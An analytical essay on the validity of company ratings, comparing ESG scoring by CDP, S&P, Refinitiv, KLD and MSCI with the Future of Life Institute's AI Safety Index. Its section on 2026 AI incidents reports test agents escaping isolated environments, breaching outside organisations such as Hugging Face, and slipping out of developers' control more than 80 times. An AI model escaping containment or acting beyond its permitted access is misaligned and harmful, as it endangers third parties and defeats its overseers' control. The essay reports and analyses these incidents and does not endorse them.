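The raters differ more in how high they grade. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, while the institute's reviewers gave it a B-. Part of the gap may exist because companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments. The raters also used different standards, which explains some of the gap. SaferAI's standard is deliberately aspirational, while the institute left more to its reviewers' judgement.

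A correlation would not show this difference, because two raters can put companies in the same order even if one rates them all adequate and the other rates none of them adequate. Berg and colleagues converted every rating to the same average and spread before comparing them, so their figures also leave out differences in level. An investor choosing between shares may need only the order, but a government deciding whether any developer is safe enough needs the level, and the two scorecards give quite different impressions of it.

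Scope can also change how companies rank. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments and ranked OpenAI first. This doesn't contradict the other two scorecards, because a company can publish good evidence about one set of promises and still have a weaker framework than a competitor.

Disagreement within the institute's panel may matter as much as disagreement between raters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains. They may be the three most careful developers, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers' general opinion of a company influenced their scores in every domain (a halo effect). Meta is fourth or tied for fourth in five domains and falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud only in current harms, the domain that depends most on benchmark results. Benchmarks leave less room for a reviewer's general opinion, but they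 also measure something different, so this is only weak evidence of a halo effect.

The reviewers' individual grades would be much better evidence. Outsiders could use them to check whether a reviewer who grades a company generously in one domain also does so in others. They could also calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that equals 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. By convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions, and the alpha for the six ESG raters was 0.55. The institute has some reason to keep the individual grades confidential, since readers might guess which of seven named experts gave a harsh grade. But it could publish alpha for each domain without identifying anyone.

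Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI are more open about their scoring. For each of their 780 combinations of company and criterion, they publish the score, the passages it is based on and their reasoning. They concede that the scoring involves subjective judgement, but a critic can find the exact point of disagreement. A second team could score the same frameworks against the same 65 criteria, with the same weights, before looking at SaferAI's scores. Scope and weights would then be identical, so any difference between the two sets of scores would come from measurement.

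## Scoring companies on what they disclose

Disclosure-based scoring rates companies on what they publish or report about themselves. Every rater that uses it has to decide how to score a company that doesn't address a criterion. SaferAI, for example, gives 0% when an AI company's framework never mentions one. A low score may then mean that a company behaves badly, or only that it has said little.

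Raters can narrow the gap by asking companies directly. CDP and S&P Global run two of the best-known questionnaires, and they treat silence differently.

### How CDP turns answers into a letter

CDP, a non-profit that began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects companies' answers to a yearly environmental questionnaire. Investors and large customers request data from companies through it. According to BSI, the British standards body, any organisation in CDP's supply-chain programme can ask its suppliers to respond, so one buyer may question hundreds of companies. A company can decline, though this is awkward when the request comes from an important customer. Companies can read the questions and the scoring method on CDP's portal before answering.

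CDP scores large companies separately on climate change, forests and water. It also asks about plastics, biodiversity and oceans, but doesn't score those answers yet, so that companies have time to learn how to report on these topics. Smaller companies get their own questionnaire, which CDP scores only on climate.

| Level | Letters | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | D−, D | Complete answers |
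| Awareness | C−, C | Understanding how environmental issues relate to the business |
| Management | B−, B | Evidence of action |
| Leadership | A−, A | Best practice |

CDP first scores a response at the disclosure level. To reach each higher level, a company needs a minimum score and must also meet every "essential criterion" for that level. For example, a retailer that earns enough points for a B but misses one essential criterion at the management level gets a C. Other ratings have similar minimum rules, which limit how far strong results in one area can offset weak results in another. CDP gives some topics more weight than others only at the top two levels.

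Gaia Company reports in a guide for businesses that the 2026 criteria for CDP's A List include outside verification of a company's emissions figures. Verification must cover all the emissions a company reports from its own operations and purchased energy, and at least 70% of those it reports from suppliers, customers and other indirect sources. A company with high emissions can meet this requirement, because verification only checks that the figures are accurate. CDP says that the overall score reflects the quality and maturity of disclosure "rather than absolute environmental performance". A heavy polluter with verified figures and a good plan can therefore outscore a cleaner company that leaves half the form blank.

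CDP scores only a company's response to its questionnaire, and ignores links and attachments unless its scoring method requires them. A company with a detailed climate plan on its website gets no credit for the plan if it leaves the relevant answers blank. When a company ignores a request or sends too little to score, CDP marks it "Did not disclose". It used to give these companies an F, which looked like a failing grade for environmental conduct but meant only that CDP lacked information. The current label is better because readers are less likely to mistake it for a finding about pollution. CDP may also leave a company unscored if it answers late or in a language that CDP doesn't score.

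British companies that respond also face an administrative fee, according to Gaia Company, which gives CDP a financial interest in their taking part.

### S&P's industry questionnaires

S&P Global's Corporate Sustainability Assessment (CSA) dates from 1999 and is aimed at investors. S&P tailors both the questionnaire and the weights to each industry. A bank has to explain how it screens loans for environmental damage, while a drug company answers questions about clinical trials. Many questions require supporting documents, and for some S&P counts only public ones, so a company can't earn full marks through its answers alone.

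S&P normally gives no points for a blank answer to a question that applies to the company. A company can say that a question doesn't apply, but it has to explain why, and S&P can reject the explanation. S&P publishes a separate ESG score in which it fills some gaps with estimates. If a company doesn't take part, S&P can still assess it from public information. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) contrasts this mix of surveys and public sources with the method of Refinitiv, a competitor now called LSEG, which uses only public information.

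S&P watches the news for scandals and lowers the score of any company that was involved in one and handled it badly. This offers some protection against companies whose questionnaire answers make them look better than they are, but only if their misconduct is already public. The scores help decide which companies enter the Dow Jones Best-in-Class indices, known until 2025 as the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices. These indices favour the best scorers in each industry, so a company may gain investors by filling in the questionnaire more thoroughly than its competitors.

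### Why large companies score higher

In 2020, Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel found that larger companies and those with more resources for producing ESG data got higher ESG scores in the ASSET4 database, which later became Refinitiv's. Refinitiv later said it had minimised the size bias. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023), in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, repeated the test on the new database and found the bias was still there.

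Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets* summarises the later results from Dobrick and colleagues, who measured size in four ways: employees, total assets, market value and revenue. On average, one extra unit of size went with 5.8 more points on the ESG score, compared with 3.5 in the earlier study. The effect was largest for the environmental score (6.7 points) and smallest for governance (3.7). Mirova doesn't define the unit. If size is measured as a natural logarithm, as is usual in such studies, a company ten times as large as another would score about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

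Later studies support the general finding but disagree about how widely it holds. *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) found that, among 4,525 American companies, larger ones scored better. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found a relationship in the same direction at every agency it examined, but its strength varied, and it was not significant for many combinations of agency and industry. This could be because part of the bias comes from comparing large firms in one industry with small firms in another, or because the smaller groups contained too few companies to show a relationship.

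There are at least three possible reasons for a size effect:

- **Large companies may perform better.** They can afford cleaner equipment and specialist safety staff, and a scandal would damage a more valuable brand.
- **They can afford people to write reports.** If a reporting team costs €500,000 a year, that is 0.005% of revenue for a company with sales of €10 billion and 1% for one with sales of €50 million.
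- **The questions may suit them.** Kiesel and Schnitzler give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a company has a water efficiency policy. A small software firm may use hardly any water and have no reason to write one.

*Sustainability Matters* (He, Lohre and van Zanten, 2025) is the best attempt to separate better performance from better reporting. It compares Refinitiv's ESG scores with scores from Robeco, an asset manager, for 3,973 companies between 2010 and 2022. Robeco's scores estimate how much a company helps or harms progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water and decent work. They are based on what the company sells, how it operates and whether it has been involved in scandals.

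ESG scores rose with all four measures of size, and companies with a sustainability committee also scored higher. Robeco's scores showed neither pattern. If anything, larger companies did slightly worse, but the largest effect was equivalent to only about one point on a 100-point scale. When He and colleagues removed scandals from the score, the size effects shrank by at least half, perhaps because journalists watch large companies more closely. A check on 2023 data from MSCI, which sells both kinds of score, gave similar but weaker results.

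This is evidence against the idea that large companies simply behave better, but it isn't conclusive. All three researchers list Robeco among their affiliations, and Robeco's score comes out well. The scores also measure different things, since a coal company with excellent safety practices still sells coal. A company with a negative score on any goal receives its lowest score as its total. A large company with many products has more chances of a bad mark, which could hide better practices elsewhere.

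Reporting staff probably don't fully explain why larger companies score higher either. He and colleagues controlled for whether a company had a sustainability committee and followed a common reporting standard, and larger companies still had higher ESG scores. But these two yes-or-no facts are a crude measure of a reporting budget, so reporting may still account for some of the remaining difference.

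Funken (2022), in *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics*, examined 83,827 yearly sets of Refinitiv scores for up to 11,792 companies. He concluded that size and transparency biases severely affected at least 75.1% of the scores, and that Refinitiv made this worse by giving missing data the worst possible mark. Correcting for the part of the bias caused by the scoring method made the scores better at predicting which companies would appear in scandals. This suggests that the size effect was not entirely real, since removing part of a real effect should have made the scores worse. But large companies also attract more press coverage for the same misconduct, so lowering their scores may improve the match with scandals anyway.

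These studies suggest that reporting accounts for a good part of the size effect, but they can't establish how much. They provide the least evidence on whether the questions themselves suit large companies.

### What a blank answer should score

The rule for scoring unanswered questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rater asks ten questions and scores each answer from 0 to 1. Company A answers six, averaging 0.8, and leaves four blank. Company B answers all ten and averages 0.6. Company A ranks higher if the rater excludes blanks, but Company B ranks higher if blanks count as zero, because A's average falls to 0.48.

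| Treatment of blanks | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | B |
| Score as 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | A |
| Leave out | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |

Company A's true score could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88, depending on the four missing answers. It deserves to lead if those answers would average more than 0.3, but its disclosures don't show whether they would.

The argument for scoring blanks as zero is that it removes the incentive to hide bad answers. If blanks get half marks, a company without a water policy gets 0.5 for saying nothing and 0 for admitting it. Leaving blanks out of the average is worse, because a company can raise its score by skipping every question it would do badly on. If blanks score zero, companies with something good to report will report it, and readers can reasonably suspect the ones that stay silent.

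In April 2020, Refinitiv began giving companies zero instead of half marks for items they didn't disclose, saying that it wanted them to disclose more. Kiesel and Schnitzler downloaded scores for the same companies and years both before and after the change. 86% of the companies lost points. The average loss was 7.8 out of 100, and some lost as many as 25. Among those that lost more than 10 points, only 40% had published a sustainability report before the change, but over 80% had two years later. They also became more likely to answer S&P's survey, and their S&P scores rose.

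Many of these companies had already begun to report more before 2020, so Kiesel and Schnitzler say they can't attribute the increase to the new rule. Regulation and investor pressure were growing over the same period and might have produced the increase anyway.

The carbon figures also support the case against scoring undisclosed data as zero. The rule was meant to penalise secrecy, but it tended to improve the relative position of companies with high emissions, probably because they already had well-established reporting. The companies with the most emissions per unit of business later reduced that ratio, but total emissions did not fall significantly.

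Scoring missing data as zero also means assuming that the company has the data and is hiding it. In *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar*, Sahin, Bax and colleagues (2022) argue that ESG data are often missing because a company doesn't have them. In their invented example, a company scores 63.01 on social issues and 54.77 on governance but has reported nothing on the environment. Counting the environment as zero gives it 44.05 overall. Averaging only the other two scores, with their weights scaled up to fill the gap, would give about 58. An investor who excludes every company below 50 would therefore exclude this one only if the missing score counted as zero.

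Sahin and colleagues propose adding a fourth score, "Missing", to the usual environmental, social and governance scores. A company's Missing score is higher the more categories it leaves empty compared with others in its sector. They include this score in the total as a measure of potential, with a weight no larger than any of the others. Using data on large American and European companies from 2017 to 2019, they report that the new total tracked financial risk better than the ordinary one.

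Measuring missing data separately is a good idea, but adding that measure to the total score is less convincing for a rating of harm. It gives a company points for information it might later disclose, which could be unfavorable. A rater could instead show the score alongside the share of questions answered.

Giving a company zero for not disclosing a fact is easiest to defend when any responsible company should have that fact, such as whether it tests a dangerous product before selling it. It is hardest to defend when the fact is expensive to collect, irrelevant to the company or illegal to publish. CDP's practice of asking new questions for a while before scoring them is a sensible compromise, since a company that still hasn't answered after several years has had a fair chance to find the answer.

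### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine AI developers on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was xAI's first failure to respond since the first edition. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies. Others asked about safety tests by outsiders, including details that public documents often leave out, such as whether the testers had financial ties to the company.

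The five companies that answered are also the five with the highest overall scores. The chance of this would be 1 in 126 if answering had nothing to do with the scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and answers give reviewers more good practices to credit. Larger safety teams may help companies both answer and score well, much as reporting staff do in ESG ratings.

Taking part in the survey also affects scores directly, because it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. xAI scored 0.65 and a D− starts at 0.7, so answering the survey might have been enough to raise its grade from an F to a D−. The 0.07 is also larger than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which Z.ai led by 0.01.

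The grades suggest that reviewers didn't apply the indicator so mechanically. Z.ai answered and got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't answer. For governance, where most of the indicators concern whistleblowing, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Answering doesn't guarantee a better grade, possibly because a candid answer can confirm that a policy doesn't exist.

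The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor strategy and implementation. It also can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that falsely claims to have a safeguard may therefore gain, while one that truthfully admits to having none may do no better than one that stays silent. The institute publishes the survey responses in full, which gives employees and journalists who know the facts a chance to catch false answers.

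Some important practices don't affect the grades because too little about them is public. For example, the institute doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A company that spends heavily on this protection therefore gets no more credit for it than one that spends almost nothing.

The institute could make the index easier to interpret by labelling each piece of missing evidence as "the company says it has no such policy", "the company declined to answer" or "no public evidence". These are different findings, and readers can't tell from an F which one applies. The institute could also publish each company's range of possible scores, as in the example of Company A, and treat the order of companies as uncertain where their ranges overlap.

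### Open models and Chinese law

A question can also be a bad fit for the company. Mistral in effect made this objection when it told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing safety features by training the model further. A company can screen such training if it runs the model on its own servers, but it has far less control if anyone can download the model.

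A rater who aims to measure harm to others shouldn't mark the question as not applicable, because the danger is greater when the developer can't control what happens after the download. It would be fairer to keep the question and add one on what open developers can do, such as testing before release how dangerous the model becomes once someone removes its safeguards.

The objection applies to only a few indicators. An open-weight developer can publish a whistleblowing policy as easily as a closed one can. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have also released open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

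American and European developers often publish voluntary policies, while Chinese developers may rely on rules set by the state. A reviewer who looks only for voluntary documents may therefore mistake a different legal system for carelessness. A study by He and colleagues found a comparable pattern in ESG ratings, where companies from developed markets scored higher than those from emerging markets, except in Robeco's scores.

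To reduce this bias, the institute gives its reviewers a short account of Chinese laws, standards and draft rules in each domain, and a list of relevant rules from Europe and American states. The reviewers decide how much this context should count.

Reviewers were right to consider the law, because a safety test protects the public equally well whether a company chose to run it or a regulator required it. But a legal duty to test is only weak evidence that a company did so, especially when neither the company nor the regulator publishes the result. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment, and it urges all three to publish safety frameworks. None of them had done so, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for safety frameworks and DeepSeek got an F. The law alone can't explain this difference, because all three companies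 operate under the same national law.

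## Highly rated companies later exposed for misconduct

Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating forecasts the outcomes it is meant to indicate, such as defaults for a credit rating or spills and fines for an environmental one. It is separate from convergent validity, which is agreement between raters. To measure predictive validity, a researcher takes ratings from one date and counts later outcomes at high-rated and low-rated companies. This takes years and good records, so most public argument about ratings relies instead on famous scandals at highly rated companies.

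### Volkswagen, Boohoo and Enron

On 10 September 2015, the owners of the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices announced their yearly selection of leading companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Results Announced for 2015 Dow Jones Sustainability Indices Review* (2015) quotes an executive at RobecoSAM, the Zurich investment firm that then ran the questionnaire behind the indices, calling them "the gold standard for corporate sustainability". The next day, Volkswagen announced that RobecoSAM had again named it the leader among carmakers, in a press release carried by 3BL Media, *Volkswagen Is World's Most Sustainable Automotive Group* (2015). A week later, Volkswagen admitted that it had systematically manipulated American emissions tests, according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen stock to be removed from Dow Jones Sustainability indices*.

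The indices' published rules require a review when a member company gets into trouble. Mondo Visione's *Volkswagen AG To Be Removed From The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices* (2015) reports that after such a review, the owners removed Volkswagen from every index in the family, effective 6 October. In its 2017 annual report, Volkswagen says it also held top positions with FTSE4Good, Sustainalytics and oekom research before the scandal, and that these raters downgraded or removed it too. The raters' close agreement about Volkswagen had been poor evidence of the company's conduct.

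MSCI rated Boohoo, a British online fashion retailer, AA, which put it in the top 15% of fashion retailers. MSCI reaffirmed the rating in June 2020, partly because of Boohoo's supply-chain labour standards (Credit Rating Research Initiative, *Boohoo Brings Criticism of ESG Rating Agencies Back to the Fore*, 2020). A few weeks later, the *Sunday Times* reported that a Leicester factory making clothes for Boohoo paid workers £3.50 an hour (Powell, 2020). Boohoo disputed that figure. But an independent review that September found the wider allegations about its suppliers "substantially true" (David Burrows, *ESG ratings*, 2020).

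MSCI can't defend this rating as a measure only of risk to the company, because Boohoo lost half its market value within a week. Warnings had also been public for years. Pendragon Stuart, a sustainability consultant, points to a Channel 4 documentary in 2017 and a *Financial Times* investigation in 2018, and notes that Boohoo disclosed nothing about how to trace its materials and labour. Sustainalytics' *boohoo group Plc* has since ranked the company 468th out of 469 retailers for ESG risk, too late to help investors in June 2020.

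Similarly, the credit agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's kept Enron, an American energy trader, at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

Volkswagen and Enron deceived regulators and auditors as well as raters, so a rater working from company documents had little chance of catching them. Boohoo's high rating is harder to excuse because newspapers had already reported the problems.

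### Why a list of scandals proves little

People remember these cases because the companies had high ratings. Journalists rarely write about a company rated AA that treats its suppliers decently for ten years, or a badly rated one that turns out to be as bad as its rating suggested. A collection of scandals among top-rated companies therefore lacks most of the information needed to judge the rating.

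Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 110 of 1,000 companies have a serious scandal within five years, and that 20 of those 110 had a top rating. The 20 cases alone would be weak evidence of how well the ratings predict scandals.

| | Top-rated companies | Scandals among them | Other companies | Scandals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| Rater Y | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |

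Stories about scandals at top-rated companies don't show whether a rater is useful or worse than useless. A journalist could write the same 20 stories about a rater whose top-rated companies are only a third as likely as the rest to have a scandal and about one whose top-rated companies are twice as likely.

Even a good rating will produce many such cases if it gives high grades to many companies. Individual cases are still worth studying to learn how the rater went wrong. In the Boohoo case, several raters gave too little weight to press reports, and they could fix that without knowing how common the problem was. Estimating how often a rating fails requires data on all the companies it covers.

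### Testing KLD's scores against pollution and fines

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) was one of the first systematic tests of such ratings. The details here come from Chatterji and colleagues' 2007 working paper. The study covered 588 large American companies that KLD had rated between 1991 and 2003. KLD marked each company yes or no on seven environmental strengths, such as recycling and pollution prevention, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems.

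The researchers compared these marks with fines and major spills two years later, and with the toxic emissions figures that regulators published that year. They allowed for each company's size and industry, then repeated the comparison while also allowing for its earlier record on the same outcome, because a company that polluted heavily in the past will probably do so again whatever its KLD rating.

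| Outcome | With one more concern | Also allowing for past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly tripled | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Fines per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Concerns therefore had some predictive validity. The total number of strengths had no significant relationship with any of these outcomes. Even the mark for pollution prevention did not significantly predict lower pollution.

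The tests covered only harms, so strengths may still predict successes such as cleaner products. The data also left out foreign factories and suppliers. A more general explanation is that KLD based many concerns on events, such as fines, but many strengths on its opinion of how well a company was managed. Chatterji and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that outsiders are poor judges of management and even a company's own managers and employees often disagree about its practices.

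Past emissions predicted later emissions much better than KLD's marks did. Together with size, industry and year, past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this to 83.2%. With the marks but without past emissions, the figure was only 74.5%. KLD could have made its ratings more accurate by relying more heavily on the regulators' data, which were public.

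KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It flagged substantial emissions at 81% of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions, but at only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales.

*Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* (2010) found that companies with the most advanced environmental reporting and management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with the law. This doesn't show that reporting causes pollution, because heavy polluters have more to manage and more people asking them about it.

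Newer research on scandals is somewhat more encouraging. Serafeim and Yoon found that ESG ratings predict later news about companies' ESG conduct, according to *ESGBERT* (2022). Funken's results for Refinitiv's corrected scores suggest the same. Both findings depend on news coverage, though, so a rating could predict which companies will get caught without predicting which ones will misbehave.

### When the rater changes old scores

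All these tests require the scores that people could see at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv had repeatedly changed its historical ESG scores. They compared copies of the data from September 2018 and September 2020 and found that Refinitiv had lowered 87% of the scores in their sample. Refinitiv often made such changes without announcing them, according to Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, a commentary on an earlier draft.

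Between those two dates, in April 2020, Refinitiv decided to score missing data as zero, which probably explains much of the drop. That decision less easily explains why, as Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found, companies whose shares did well in a given year tended to get upgrades in the rewritten environmental and social scores. For example, companies with higher returns in 2013 received better scores for 2014.

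The rewriting affects tests of whether good ratings predict good returns. Companies with higher ESG scores had better stock market performance in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. An investor choosing shares in 2014 had only the original scores, so she could not have benefited from the apparent success of the later ones.

Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a spokesperson for the provider rejected the allegation of unannounced changes. Refinitiv also treats scores as provisional until they are five years old, according to *ESG, Risk, and (Tail) Dependence* (2021). Correcting an old error is reasonable and may make the data describe the past more accurately. But a rater who does so should keep the original score too. Otherwise a scandal could lower a company's score for the years before anyone knew about it, and a later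 researcher would credit the rater with foresight.

### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two top-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, for which the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

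Meta, in fourth place, has also had an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one outside testing firm. If that is right, the incidents aren't entirely independent evidence about the three companies. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That would include Google DeepMind, though a lab can identify the challenge without having had a breach.

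One reading is that the grades did not reflect operational failures. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that only Google DeepMind matched. It ranked OpenAI first in that domain because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. None of the six indicators in the domain covers whether a company can run a dangerous test without endangering others. A company could therefore earn credit for testing more while increasing the chance of an accident.

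The institute gave the danger some attention. It urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying models widely within the company, and it gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes controls on misbehaving models inside a company. A C+ also falls far short of certifying that a company is safe. Still, readers would have learned little from the grades about which companies' tests might harm a third party.

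California's lawsuit supports this reading if its allegations are true. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. If so, someone who had inspected that environment beforehand might have given OpenAI a lower grade, but the institute's reviewers had only public documents and the company's survey answers. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem, and no court has ruled on the claims.

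Alternatively, more open companies may report more of their failures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate attacks. A company that doesn't monitor its agents might have had just as many incidents without noticing any.

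But openness may not be entirely voluntary. OpenAI faces pressure from California's attorney general that developers in Hangzhou or Paris don't. The state served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and alleges that its lack of transparency still hides the full extent of the problem.

If two of the nine graded companies had disclosed breaches at random, the chance that they would be the top two is 1 in 36. Something other than luck probably links high grades to disclosed incidents, but it could be candour, the amount of testing, more capable models or a mix of these. Candour does more than the others to explain why the leaders also lead the list of known incidents, but it doesn't excuse the gap in the index, because a company can be honest about running unsafe tests.

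### What a proper test of the grades would need

A count of disclosed incidents is a poor test of AI safety ratings, just as a list of scandals is a poor test of ESG ratings, because neither gives a rate. Suppose Company A finds 80 incidents in four million test runs, and Company B finds 5 in 50,000. Company A has more incidents, but its rate is 20 per million runs, compared with 100 for Company B. Even these rates would mislead if Company B investigated only one suspicious run in ten.

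A useful record would cover every graded company and include:

- one definition of an incident, with levels of severity, so that an agent breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't count the same as one opening a forbidden file
- the date each incident happened and the date it became public
- who discovered it, such as the developer, the victim or a regulator
- how many tests each company ran, how risky they were and how closely it monitored them

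The difference between the two dates matters because some of Anthropic's breaches happened before the institute stopped collecting evidence but became public only afterwards. The grades did not reflect those breaches, and they also failed to predict the July attack on Hugging Face, which had not yet happened.

The institute would need to preserve its original grades, including any it later corrects. Researchers could then test whether the grades predict incidents better than each company's past record does, as Chatterji and colleagues did with pollution. KLD's results suggest that it would be hard to predict better than the past record. If so, the institute should give more weight to its indicator on major incidents, provided that it doesn't mark companies down for finding more incidents because they looked harder.

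With only nine companies, a rank correlation between grades and later incident rates must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderately good index would often fail the test. Including minor incidents and near misses would make each company's rate more reliable, but it wouldn't increase the number of companies. Repeating the test with later editions would help only a little if the grades barely change between them.

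Outside assessors could supply some of the missing records. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro reports that assessors can get access to monitoring systems, training data and technical documents, as their work requires. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions. This access could reveal failures OpenAI has missed, but comparing developers would require similar access at the other eight and a shared definition of an incident.

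## Who pays the rater

An AI company decides whether to admit outside assessors and which records to show them. An assessor who hopes to return next year has a reason not to upset the company, even if the company doesn't pay them. Rating agencies that depend on fees from the companies they rate face a similar pressure, and researchers have studied its effects for decades.

### Four ways to fund a rating

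| Funding | Example | Whom the rater may want to please |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | Credit ratings from Moody's, S&P Global and Fitch | The companies it rates, or the sellers of the securities it rates |
| Subscriber-pays | MSCI's ESG ratings | Investors, including those who already own what it rates |
| Donor-funded | The AI Safety Index | Donors, who usually support a cause |
| Publicly funded | Tests by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, who may want to attract or protect companies |

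Subscribers lose money when a bond defaults, so they have less reason than issuers to want generous ratings. But a subscribing fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds has to sell a bond when the rater downgrades it, often at a bad price, so it may prefer a rater who is slow to downgrade.

Donors and governments can push a rater toward harsher or more lenient ratings. A foundation that believes AI companies are reckless may not renew its grant to a rater who finds most of them careful. A government that has just persuaded a developer to open a large office may not want its own agency to give that developer an F.

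### Why credit raters began to charge issuers

For about sixty years, credit raters sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, offers several possible reasons. Cheap photocopying let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened investors, so issuers became more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them. Regulations also required many banks and funds to consider ratings, so issuers needed a rating to sell their bonds.

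Photocopying mattered because a rating is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose a rating costs $50,000 to produce and is worth $1,000 to each of 100 funds. If the funds split the cost equally, they gain $50,000 between them. But if 60 of them wait to copy the rating, the rater can collect at most $40,000 from the other 40, which is less than the rating costs, so it stops rating that bond.

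Under the issuer-pays model, the issuer covers the cost of the rating, so everyone can read it and small investors get the same information as large ones. But the rater then depends for its income on the companies it judges.

### Rating inflation

In rating inflation, a rater bends its judgement to keep a client. An analyst may think a bond deserves an A while knowing that the bank selling it wants AA and could hire another agency. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of this conflict. In a simplified form, inflating pays if

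fee > chance of exposure × future profits lost through exposure

For example, suppose the fee is $500,000 and exposure would cost the agency $8 million in future business. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $400,000, so inflating the rating is profitable. It stops being profitable if the chance rises to 10%, because the expected loss is then $800,000.

Bolton and colleagues find that raters inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when raters expect less damage to their reputations. Both conditions are more likely in a boom, when few borrowers default and generous ratings are rarely exposed.

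Creditors can learn something from a rating even when they know it is inflated, according to the model in Goldstein and Huang's *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (2020). The inflation can still do harm, because a company that borrows more cheaply may invest differently.

### Rating shopping

Published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest, because an issuer can obtain several ratings and publish only the best, a practice called rating shopping. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that each agency's estimate is unbiased and shows that the published ratings are biased anyway.

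Suppose two raters estimate a bond's quality with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the size of the difference between them. The average is unbiased, but the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13. The higher of two honest ratings therefore overstates quality by half of that, or about 0.56 standard deviations, on average. For the highest of three, the figure is about 0.85.

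If a bond's true score is 70 and a typical error is 5 points, the higher of two ratings will average about 72.8 and the highest of three about 74.2. If a typical error is only 1 point, the higher of two will average 70.6, so shopping for a better rating is hardly worthwhile. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings had shown no obvious bias even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. Ordinary bonds were simple enough that the agencies nearly agreed. The complicated securities of the 2000s left more room for honest disagreement, which gave issuers more reason to shop.

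The effect can be larger when a security has to cross a threshold. Suppose a security's true quality is one standard deviation below the AAA line. A single rater would give it AAA 16% of the time. The chance that at least one rater does so is 29% with two raters and 40% with three.

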